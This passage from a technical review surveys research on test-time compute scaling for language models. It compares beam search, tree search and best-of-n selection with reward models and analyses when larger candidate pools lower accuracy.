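With perplexity as the score, wider beams didn't help Qwen and appeared to lower accuracy for Llama and Mistral. Those declines are uncertain because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The contrast between the two scores fits the theory's general claim that a less noisy score supports a wider search. It doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues inferred the useful widths from the accuracies rather than measuring Δ and σ.

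Dalal and colleagues also traced individual decisions by Mistral on biology questions, where accuracy with perplexity scoring was 63.0% at width 1 and 59.7% at width 4. In one case, the search dropped a correct path because it scored 0.009 lower than a wrong one. The top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. They suggest checking these margins before widening a beam, since small margins may mean that the scores can't separate good steps from bad ones. Another test that takes little compute is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems with known answers.

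They examined 25 questions that the generator answered correctly at width 1 but wrongly at width 4, and the wrong solutions consistently scored higher. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search for high scores should find higher-scoring solutions whether or not they are correct, and the sample includes only questions on which the wider search did worse.

### Beams that follow the generator's own probabilities

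Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, report an even less favourable result for beam search. They tested eight open models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy stayed flat or fell as they widened the beam. It dropped sharply for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam held more than two candidates.

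They compared beam search with a beam of eight to majority voting over eight independent solutions, for seven of the models on four test sets. Majority voting was better in 24 of the 28 comparisons and tied in two. One of the largest gaps was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2024, where beam search solved 33% of the problems and majority voting solved 83%. Each AIME set has only 15 or 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the overall pattern is consistent.

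These beams kept the partial answers to which the generator assigned the highest probability, with no separate reward model to score them. The result is therefore closer to the perplexity experiment of Dalal and colleagues than to the search of Snell and colleagues. It shows that a model's own probabilities are a poor guide for search on these problems. A learned reward model can make different mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about when search guided by one would turn over.

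### More recent reward models

Several newer experiments vary the amount of search guided by a learned scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares ways of training a process reward model.

This 2026 paper runs beam search with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, keeping four prefixes and sampling 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With 12 continuations, a reward model trained with the paper's own method, which combines labels on steps and on final answers, beat one trained on final answers alone by 4.9% on two sets of mathematics problems. A reward model trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations. The training method therefore matters for beam search as well as for best-of-n.

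*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tests beam search on open-ended questions, with a language model judging partial answers. The search generated 4, 8 or 20 continuations per step and kept one, two or five of them, respectively. Larger budgets improved the results in every setting. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, however, beam search did worse than generating one answer, particularly at the smaller budgets. The judge also had the grading criteria for each question, which a reward model would not normally have.

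*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that greedy step search with eight candidates per step did slightly better than best-of-8. The search used a 72B process reward model and best-of-8 used a 72B outcome reward model, so the difference may come from the reward models. Cinquin and colleagues summarize the paper differently, saying it found greedy search generally worse than best-of-n. The paper itself suggests that search would work better with a model that predicts future success than with one that judges whether the current step is correct.

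### Monte Carlo tree search

Cinquin and colleagues compared several tree searches with best-of-8 on 23 sets of math problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and all the methods in the table used the same 7B process reward model.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, score of last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, four prefixes | 71.8% | 202 |
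| Greedy step search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy step search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search and MCTS did not perform significantly differently from best-of-8, but they generated about 2.5 and 11 times as much text, respectively. Coverage with eight samples was 79.8%, so the generator often found correct solutions that the reward model failed to rank first. Best-first search was much worse, partly because it reached a complete solution only 53% of the time.

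The average for MCTS is somewhat misleading because of one dataset, MMLU-STEM, on which MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that dataset, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. MCTS also had the best average rank of all the tree searches. Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to MCTS using only the scores of complete solutions, which are more reliable than the scores of early steps.

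The poor results that Snell and colleagues got with lookahead search may not apply to an MCTS that scores only complete solutions. They considered lookahead largely representative of how MCTS would work at answer time, but their version simulated at most three further steps, so it still relied on scores for unfinished solutions.

This comparison tested most methods at only one budget, which can't reveal a turnover point. The exception is greedy step search, whose average accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points when the number of candidates per step rose from 6 to 20. That change is too small to count as a clear fall, but generating more than three times as much text did not improve accuracy.

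## Are easy or hard problems more exposed to the fall?

The clearest absolute fall has appeared on easy problems, where accuracy has the most room to drop. Snell and colleagues found that beam search lost accuracy on easy problems as its budget grew, while it stayed ahead of best-of-n on problems of medium difficulty. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found that search falls furthest behind independent sampling on hard problems. Both findings can be right, because search can trail independent sampling without losing accuracy as its budget grows. On hard problems, reward models often fail to pick out the few correct answers, which keeps accuracy low even where it doesn't fall.

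### Search against independent sampling

Yu and colleagues ran beam search with two 7B generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH. They guided the search with two kinds of learned model, outcome value models and process reward models. An *outcome value model* estimates the probability that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Each was trained on its own generator's solutions, 50 per training problem for GSM8K and 100 for MATH, labeled by whether the final answer was correct. The process reward models were trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of automatically generated step labels.

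A search with sample size b keeps b partial solutions at each step and draws eight continuations of each. It ends with b complete solutions, which Yu and colleagues compared with b independent ones. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions was correct.

On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model beat independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points at sample size 1, but it had fallen behind by sample size 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided by the value model at sample size 4 and led by about 20 points at 32.

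The next table gives the results for DeepSeekMath by the MATH dataset's difficulty levels. Each number is the coverage of search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points.

| Problems | Value model, size 1 | Value model, size 32 | Process reward model, size 1 | Process reward model, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
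| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At sample size 32, the value model's deficit grows steadily with problem difficulty. The process reward model's deficit is larger at every level and peaks at level 4. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd contributed to the process reward model's weaker results.

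The last two rows show results with one difficulty level removed from the training data. The removal widened the value model's deficit by 6.5 points at level 4 and 8.9 at level 5, but the process reward model's by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. The generators had not trained on the missing level either, so the scoring model may not be the only cause of the wider deficits.

These deficits are crossovers, because coverage kept rising with sample size under search, but more slowly than under independent sampling. Yu and colleagues found something closer to an absolute fall when they kept eight partial solutions and increased the number of candidates drawn at each step. On MATH, the extra candidates did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

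The comparison also favors search, because a search of size b generates roughly eight times as much text as b independent solutions. At equal compute, a search of size 1 would be compared with about eight independent solutions. Search's early lead would then be smaller or absent, and its deficit at size 32 would be larger.

### Did the search discard the right paths?

Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether failed searches never found a promising path or found one and dropped it. They examined searches that used the value model, kept eight partial solutions and drew 64 candidates per step. They had the generator complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any completion reached the correct answer.

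In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the generator and dataset, some step had valid candidates and the search kept none of them. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step. Searches lost their last valid path most often at steps where few of the candidates were valid.

This test can overcount the value model's selection errors on hard problems. Suppose that every candidate at some step has the same 1% chance of leading to the correct answer. The 64 candidates receive 1,024 completions in total, so at least one candidate will almost certainly count as valid. The eight that the search keeps receive only 128 of those completions, and there is a 28% chance that all 128 fail. The test would then record a selection error even though no candidate was better than any other. Keeping a "valid" path also doesn't guarantee a correct solution, since 15 of its 16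 completions may have failed.

A second experiment gives better evidence of a real weakness. Yu and colleagues drew eight candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring ones. At the highest randomness setting, where scores had little influence, the draw preserved a valid path more often than the value model's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two levels left out of training. Random selection would have no such advantage if all candidates were equally good, so the top-ranked ones must have been either worse than average or too similar to one another. The problem was more serious on harder and less familiar material.

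### Reconciling the two results

Search that loses variety scores lower on coverage, even if it returns the right answer more often. Suppose a generator solves a problem 5% of the time. A set of 32 independent solutions then contains a correct one 81% of the time. Suppose a search instead produces 32 solutions that share the same opening steps, and that all 32 are correct 30% of the time and all are wrong otherwise. Its coverage is 51 points lower, but it returns the right answer 30% of the time no matter what rule makes the final choice. To match that with the independent solutions, the rule must pick a correct one in at least 37% of the sets that contain one. Majority voting would rarely do so when only one or two of the 32 solutions are correct.

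The two studies also treated independent sampling differently. Snell and colleagues applied weighted best-of-n to the independent solutions, so errors in the reward model could hurt both sampling and search. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which is equivalent to giving both methods a perfect final selection. Scoring errors could therefore hurt only search, which used the scores to choose its steps.

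The studies also defined "hard" differently. The MATH levels are fixed labels, and DeepSeekMath may often solve a given level 5 problem. Snell and colleagues sorted problems by how often their own generator solved them, and found that this measure predicted the value of extra compute better than the dataset's labels did.

The results are easiest to compare at sample size 1, where coverage is the accuracy of the one solution. At that size, Yu and colleagues' search helped most at levels 2 to 4 and less at levels 1 and 5. Snell and colleagues found a similar pattern, with search helping on problems of medium difficulty but not on the hardest ones. Both studies also found that search loses its advantage as the budget grows. Yu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of a selected answer at larger sizes, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the fall on easy problems.

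There is also a theoretical reason to expect search to help with long problems. If a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time, only one independent solution in 1,024 is entirely correct. A search that can identify correct steps needs only a few candidates per step. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a beam search that prunes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only on complete answers. The number of samples this beam search needs depends mainly on how rare the right token is at each step, whereas existing guarantees for best-of-n can require a number that grows exponentially with length.

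The guarantee from He and colleagues assumes that the beginning of the correct answer is always more probable, on average per token, than any alternative. Without this assumption, they construct a case in which a beam of one usually discards the correct answer however many samples it draws. In another constructed case, with a more favorable generator, the right token has a 2% chance at every position, and ordinary beam search still drops the correct answer at least half the time with up to 156 samples per prefix. Some wrong tokens turn up more often than expected by chance and crowd out the right one. Their method therefore discards tokens with a low estimated probability before ranking the rest.

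### Why rare correct answers are harder to select

Even if a reward model makes errors at the same rate on every problem, they do more damage when correct answers are rare. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, analyze a simple reward model that gives each answer a score of 1 or 0. All correct answers score 1, but so does a fraction α of the wrong ones. If the generator is correct with probability p, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

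p / (p + (1 − p)α).

When α is 5%, 5% of wrong answers score 1. If the generator solves a problem 50% of the time, 1,000 answers will include about 500 correct ones and 25 wrong ones that score 1, so a random choice among those 525 is correct about 95% of the time. If the generator solves the problem only 1% of the time, about 10 correct answers and 50 wrong ones score 1, and a random choice among those 60 is correct about 17% of the time.

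| Candidates | Solved 50% of the time: coverage | Accuracy | Solved 1% of the time: coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% | 4% | 4% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 95% | 15% | 11% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 95% | 47% | 16% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 95% | 92% | 17% |

Best-of-n is still 17 times as likely as a single attempt to solve the hard problem. But it usually returns a wrong answer, even though a pool of 256 contains a correct one 92% of the time. Accuracy plateaus in this case. It would fall only if some wrong answers outranked the correct ones, because best-of-n can only get worse if quality declines toward the top of the reward model's ranking.

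Suppose that another 0.1% of wrong answers score 2, above every correct answer. On the easy problem, accuracy now peaks at 95% with about 10 candidates and drops to 58% with 1,000. On the hard problem, it peaks at 15% with about 67 candidates and drops to 6% with 1,000. With the same reward model, accuracy peaks sooner on the easy problem and falls by more percentage points, because a few candidates are enough to get the full benefit of selection there. The hard problem loses a larger share of its peak accuracy, but its peak is much lower.

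Averaging over easy and hard problems could hide this difference. If a test set contains many hard problems, their slow gains may keep the average rising even after performance on the easy problems has started to fall.

### Do error rates change with difficulty?

The example assumes that reward models overrate the same fraction of wrong answers on easy and hard problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Variation in Verification*, using 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning and then judged each answer correct or incorrect. On harder problems, they rejected more of the correct answers but were not consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones.

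Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems their own solutions are more often wrong, so they reject correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found errors in the verifier's own solution in 39% of the wrongful rejections in their hard group.

Selection also works worse on hard problems because reward models reject some correct answers. If the reward model in the example also rejects half of the correct answers, accuracy levels off at 9% instead of 17% on the hard problem, and at 91% instead of 95% on the easy one. Agrawal and colleagues describe wrongful rejections as merely slowing best-of-n down, but they prove this only for a reward model that never accepts a wrong answer.

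The generator had a stronger effect on the detection of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contain contradictions or other visible errors, while those from strong generators tend to follow consistently from a mistake. A better generator makes a problem easier, but the errors that remain can therefore be harder to detect. If a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 83% of the wrong ones, selecting from the answers it accepts can raise accuracy only from 50% to 55%.

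These verifiers output only yes or no, and a reward model that outputs graded scores may behave differently. But process reward models have a related problem. Agrawal and colleagues report that a 7B Qwen process reward model marked 69% of incorrect steps as correct on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgment. They attribute such errors partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the labeled steps are correct but only 14% of complete solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps.

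### The best method also depends on the models

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) varied the generator, the process reward model and problem difficulty in the same set of experiments. The generators ranged from 0.5B to 72B parameters, and the seven process reward models ranged from 1.5B to 72B. The experiments compared best-of-n, beam search and diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which splits the budget among independent searches. Most budgets were between 4 and 256 samples.

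Difficulty was defined by fixed success rates rather than equal-sized groups. A problem was easy if the generator solved it at least 50% of the time, medium between 10% and 50%, and hard below 10%. Splitting problems into five equal groups always produces a "hardest" fifth, even when few problems are hard for the generator. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 76% of the MATH problems more than 80% of the time, so at least three of its five groups would contain only easy problems.

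With generators smaller than 7B, best-of-n was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found. From 7B to 32B, DVTS did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search was better on hard ones. At 72B, best-of-n was best at every level. Liu and colleagues think that large generators reason well enough not to need help choosing each step. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may also be because large generators' errors are harder for a reward model to detect.

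Changing the reward model could reverse whether search or best-of-n did better. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, search guided by the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math reward models improved substantially as the budget grew. With Math-Shepherd or the RLHFlow models, search remained poor and sometimes did worse than majority voting, and best-of-n usually did better with the same scores. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because these reward models were trained on other generators' solutions. Search that uses unreliable scores to select every step can then get stuck among poor solutions. This is also a reason for caution about the large deficits that Yu and colleagues found with process reward models trained on Math-Shepherd data.

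Part of the difference comes from length. One RLHFlow model favored short solutions and led beam search to wrong answers. Another, trained on solutions about 40% longer, led the search to generate nearly twice as much text. A preference for short solutions may be harmful only on hard problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that short solutions from Qwen3-32B were more accurate than long ones on easy problems (75% against 63%) but less accurate on hard problems (22% against 45%). For DeepSeek-R1, short solutions were more accurate on both.

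The final selection rule also mattered for some reward models. With the Skywork 7B model's last-step scores, picking the highest-scoring solution gave 84.4% on MATH, while picking the answer with the highest total score across solutions gave 87.0%. With the Qwen2.5-Math 7B model, both rules gave 87.6%. Its developers had used a language model to remove wrong steps labeled as correct from the training data, and Liu and colleagues believe this filtering made its high scores more trustworthy.

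Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on MATH from 26.0% to 66.2% by adapting the method to the models and problems. The same approach raised Qwen2.5-72B only from 83.8% to 91.8%, since that model already solved most of the problems. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, coverage improved a lot with budget but accuracy improved only moderately, as expected from the example with rare correct answers. When they raised the budget for the 1B model to 512, its AIME score dropped from 16.7% to 10.0%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30, which is too small to establish a fall.

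### Setting the budget by difficulty

If easy problems need few candidates and hard ones need many, a fixed pool size wastes compute. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, writes the gain in coverage from one more sample after k samples as

γ(1 − γ)^k,

where γ is the generator's success rate on the problem. This is largest when γ = 1/(k + 1). A 16th sample therefore adds most to the coverage of a problem that the generator solves one time in 16, where the gain is 2.4 percentage points. It adds 0.1 points if the success rate is 0.1%, and almost nothing if the rate is 50%. The paper predicts the difficulty of each problem and gives larger budgets to those that look hard but solvable, and smaller ones to those that look easy or hopeless.

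A system usually has to estimate a problem's difficulty without an answer key. *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that process reward scores, averaged over the problems at each MATH level, vary linearly with the level. Averaged scores can separate groups of problems more reliably than single scores can separate individual problems. A problem may also look easy because the reward model overrates wrong answers to it.

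In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, Zuo and Zhu (2025) generate a few answers to every question and set a question aside once one of its answers scores above a threshold, so they don't need to predict difficulty separately. The remaining compute goes to the other questions, and some variants prioritize those that seem solvable. Zuo and Zhu report improvements of up to 11.1 percentage points on MATH over giving every question the same amount of compute.

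The method assumes the scores are accurate enough to show when a question has been solved. In the earlier example with α = 5% and a threshold between 0 and 1, it would stop sampling the easy problem after about two answers, with a 95% chance of having found a correct one. It would stop on the hard problem after about 17, and the chosen answer would be wrong 83% of the time. Stopping at the first answer above the threshold does have one advantage over using a large fixed pool, because the method seldom searches an easy problem long enough to find the very rare wrong answers that outrank correct ones.

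Other methods decide when to stop by predicting how much the score would improve. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) reviews several. One, by Damani and colleagues, trains a model to predict how much each prompt would gain from more samples, then divides a fixed total budget accordingly. Another, AdaBoN, uses the scores from a first batch of answers to set the size of the second.

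Jacobson and colleagues' method draws one batch of answers, then a second only if the expected improvement justifies the extra computation and waiting time. It measures improvement by how highly the best answer ranks, as a quantile, among the generator's answers to the same prompt. This makes scores comparable across prompts, but it assumes that a higher quantile is always better. If quality falls near the top of the ranking, the method can spend computation on a second batch that raises the quantile but lowers the chance of a correct answer.

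## How often do recent reward models show the fall?

In recent best-of-n experiments, answer quality mostly rises and then levels off when the reward model suits the task. Clear falls still occur, some of them large, chiefly in code generation and with small or older reward models. In the most systematic count, Gui and colleagues audited 13 reward models on five tasks and found that the highest-scoring answers were worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations. That count depends heavily on the tasks and pool sizes in the audit.

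### Estimating a curve from one pool

Generating a new pool for every n would take a lot of compute, so experimenters usually generate K answers per problem once and calculate the whole curve from them. The WebGPT formula from the worked example averages the result over every possible pool of n answers from the K. If several answers have the same score, each gets the average correctness of the tied answers, which is the expected result of breaking ties at random. The published curve is the average over all problems.

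With 32 answers per problem, the estimate for n = 8 places 25% of its weight on the highest-scoring answer and 70% on the top four. At n = 32, all the weight is on the highest-scoring answer, so each problem contributes a single right or wrong result. If about half of 512 problems are correct, the standard error at n = 32 is 2.2 percentage points. The curve still looks smooth because neighboring points reuse the same answers.

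The measured peak is the highest of several noisy estimates, so it is probably high partly by luck, which exaggerates the drop from there to the end of the curve. Gui and colleagues therefore use intervals wide enough to hold for all the tested pool sizes at once, and count a fall only if the whole interval for the drop lies above zero.

The formula applies only up to n = K. Drawing repeatedly from the same 32 answers doesn't extend its range, since a large draw just returns the best-scoring of the 32. A defect near the top of the ranking can be too rare to affect the measured curve and still cause a fall in larger pools, so Gui and colleagues advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool used to measure it.

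### An audit of 13 reward models

The audit reuses answers that Frick and colleagues released in 2024. Four generators (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) supplied 32 answers per prompt, with about 510 prompts for each task. The tasks are math problems (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a broad multiple-choice test (MMLU-Pro), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and programming problems (MBPP-Plus). The reward models range from 1.8B to 340B parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

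For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues compared how often the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt were correct with the average for all 32. Best-of-n selects one of these four 43% of the time at n = 4 and 95% at n = 16. If they are correct less often than average, a large pool will usually do worse than a single random answer. They were correct less often than average in six combinations, all on MBPP-Plus.

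| Reward model on MBPP-Plus | Pairs ranked correctly | Top eighth minus average (points) | Best n | Loss from best n to 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

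Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise and fall; the interval for its loss was 1.8 to 10.0 points. Nemotron-340B, InternLM2-7B and Starling-7B made results worse from the second candidate on, with no initial rise, because they ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than not. The evidence of a fall is weaker for InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama-8B. Limiting n appeared to help both, but the gains were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

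The fall appeared in six of 65 cases (9%), but all six were among the 13 cases on the programming task (46%). The overall rate therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the reward models. The cases also aren't independent, because all 13 reward models scored the same answers.

The audit could also have missed smaller falls. The interval for Eurus-RM-7B extends about four points on either side of the estimate, so a fall of three points would probably not have counted. Changing the size of the top group made little difference. With the top two answers instead of the top four, one case on GPQA was added to the six, and with the top eight, Eurus-RM-7B moved just above average.

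As a check, the researchers included a crude scoring rule based on verbosity. Its top-ranked answers were worse than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect failures on non-programming tasks.

The results on MBPP-Plus also varied with the generator. The answers that Eurus-RM-7B ranked highest were 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. Going from the best n to n = 32 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with Llama and 17.8 with Claude. For each of the other five reward models in the table, the top-ranked answers were also better than average with some generators and worse with others. A value of n that is safe for one generator may therefore lower accuracy for another, even with the same reward model and problems.

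### Predicting where a large pool will do harm

The quality of the top-ranked answers should be a better warning sign than overall ranking accuracy, since best-of-n selects answers from the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each case into two halves. They used one half to measure both statistics and choose a limit on n, then checked on the other half whether the limit helped. Swapping the halves and repeating the process gave 130 tests. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight on MBPP-Plus and one on GPQA.

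Given one test where the limit helped and one where it didn't, the quality of the top eighth identifies the riskier one 98.3% of the time. Ranking accuracy over all pairs does so 97.2% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the scores at the top, which requires no answer key, identifies the riskier test only 35.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

In theory, a reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still fail on the answers it scores highest. The simulations described earlier include such a case, but the audit contains no clear real example. All six reward models with bad top groups ranked fewer than 54% of pairs correctly on the same task, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. Measuring the top group also shows roughly at what pool size the failure begins. Both measurements need labeled answers from the task and generator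 in question.

### Larger pools on mathematics

The audit stops at 32 candidates, but in a second experiment Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four newer reward models scored the answers: three from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series and the 8B Tulu-3 model. The table gives the results with each question and answer in the reward model's normal chat format.

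| Reward model | MATH: best n | MATH: loss by n = 256 (points) | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: loss by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1B | 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Skywork 3B | 160 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Skywork 4B | 256 | none | 24 | 0.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 64 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.3 |

Seven of the eight curves peak before 256 candidates, but no loss exceeds 0.7 points and none is statistically clear, so the curves are effectively plateaus. On GSM8K, candidates beyond the first two dozen produced no gain. On MATH, the intervals are consistent with a modest fall, of up to 2.8 points for the smallest Skywork model.

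The only clear fall was the six-point drop described earlier, when Tulu-3 was given only the answers to the MATH problems. Accuracy there peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64. Removing the questions caused no clear fall on GSM8K or with any Skywork model. Pairing each answer with the wrong question, in the normal format, did less harm. Tulu-3 lost 1.0 point and the largest Skywork model lost 2.3 points, but neither was a clear fall.

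When Tulu-3 received only the answer, its top-ranked answers were shorter, contained fewer equations and were less likely to put the final result in the box that the researchers' grading program looks for. The fall may therefore be partly a loss of correct formatting, as well as of correct reasoning.

### Large falls with a small generator

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports much larger falls for ordinary best-of-n, which it uses as the baseline for a new selection rule. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and the main reward model was an older one from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected chat data. The tests used pools of up to 512 answers on GSM8K, 500 MATH problems and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

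| Test | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 7.7 |
| MATH | 11.5% | 8.5% | 3.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 15.6 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, selection reduced accuracy by nine-tenths from its peak. The reward model had clearly learned little that helped it judge these tasks. Its age can't fully explain the fall, because two small, newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6B and 1B parameters, also showed a fall on GSM8K, where the older model outperformed both.

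Format also played a part. The GSM8K prompt required the final number on a line beginning with four hash marks, and Yu, Wu and Block report that high-scoring wrong answers often did not follow this instruction. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000. The solution halves the wrong person's load, gets 50 pounds instead of 100, and omits the required line. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted solution ranked 976th.

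The laundry solution also gets the mathematics wrong, but the paper notes that on easier problems most answers contain the right result and not all follow the format. Strict grading would mark some of those correct answers wrong. The low scores on MATH also suggest formatting errors. The 3B model peaks at 11.5% here, while Liu and colleagues measured 26.0% on MATH for single answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model in the same family. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, so even guessing should score well above 1.7%. Some of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from formatting errors rather than from choosing worse reasoning. Those errors are still a problem for anyone whose software depends on the format.

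### Pools of 8,192

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n with far larger pools in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, again as a baseline for a new method. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem, drew 50 random subsets of up to 8,192 answers, and averaged the results. Their four reward models were a 1.4B model from OpenAssistant, a 2B model based on Gemma, a 3B model based on Llama, and ArmoRM, which is based on Llama 3 8B.

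The next table compares accuracy at n = 8,192 with the accuracy of a single answer. The figures are relative changes, so +10% would take a generator from 50% to 55%.

| Test and generator | OpenAssistant | Gemma-based | Llama-based | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
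| GSM8K, Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Mini | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Small | −4.9% | +5.3% | +20.0% | +8.4% |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

Selecting answers with the OpenAssistant reward model usually gave worse results than taking a single answer without selection. On GSM8K its curves rose first, showing the full rise and fall. The other three reward models ended above the single answer in every row. They also did so on about 200 college-level mathematics and chemistry questions, though the margins of error there are wide.

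The table can't show whether a curve that ended above its starting point had fallen from a higher peak. But Huang and colleagues report that some of the curves kept rising with n, particularly where the reward model seemed to have been trained on similar answers. As an example, they plotted the scores for one GSM8K problem. Under ArmoRM, the top-scoring answer was correct, so a large enough pool always gives the right answer to that problem.

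### Why the studies disagree

The strength of the reward model explains much of the variation in results. Huang and colleagues kept the problems, generators and pool size fixed, and changing only the reward model turned a loss into a large gain. The biggest falls in both their study and that of Yu, Wu and Block involve OpenAssistant reward models, so the two studies are less independent as evidence of a widespread problem than they look.

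A reward model's strength has to be judged on the task it is used for. Nemotron-340B is the largest reward model in the audit and hurt results only on programming problems. In the tests with the 3B generator, accuracy with the same OpenAssistant model fell from its peak by a tenth on GSM8K and by nine-tenths on BIG-Bench Hard.

Pool size matters less than one might expect. Eurus-RM-7B had lost 5.9 points by n = 32, while ArmoRM still brought large gains at n = 8,192. Testing over a short range of n can hide falls but can't create them, so the audit's 6 in 65 counts only early falls.

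These three factors don't account for everything. Gui and colleagues and Yu, Wu and Block both tested the 1B Skywork model on GSM8K. One study found a plateau, with a loss of at most 1.7 points by n = 256. The other found a fall, although it went only one doubling further, to n = 512.

The generators and their sampling settings differed. Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answers at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.8 and skipped the least likely words. Llama-3.2-3B used a temperature of 1.0, which tends to produce more odd answers for a reward model to misjudge. The required answer formats also differed. Any of these differences could move the turnover point without a change in the reward model, but no experiment has separated their effects.

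### Chat

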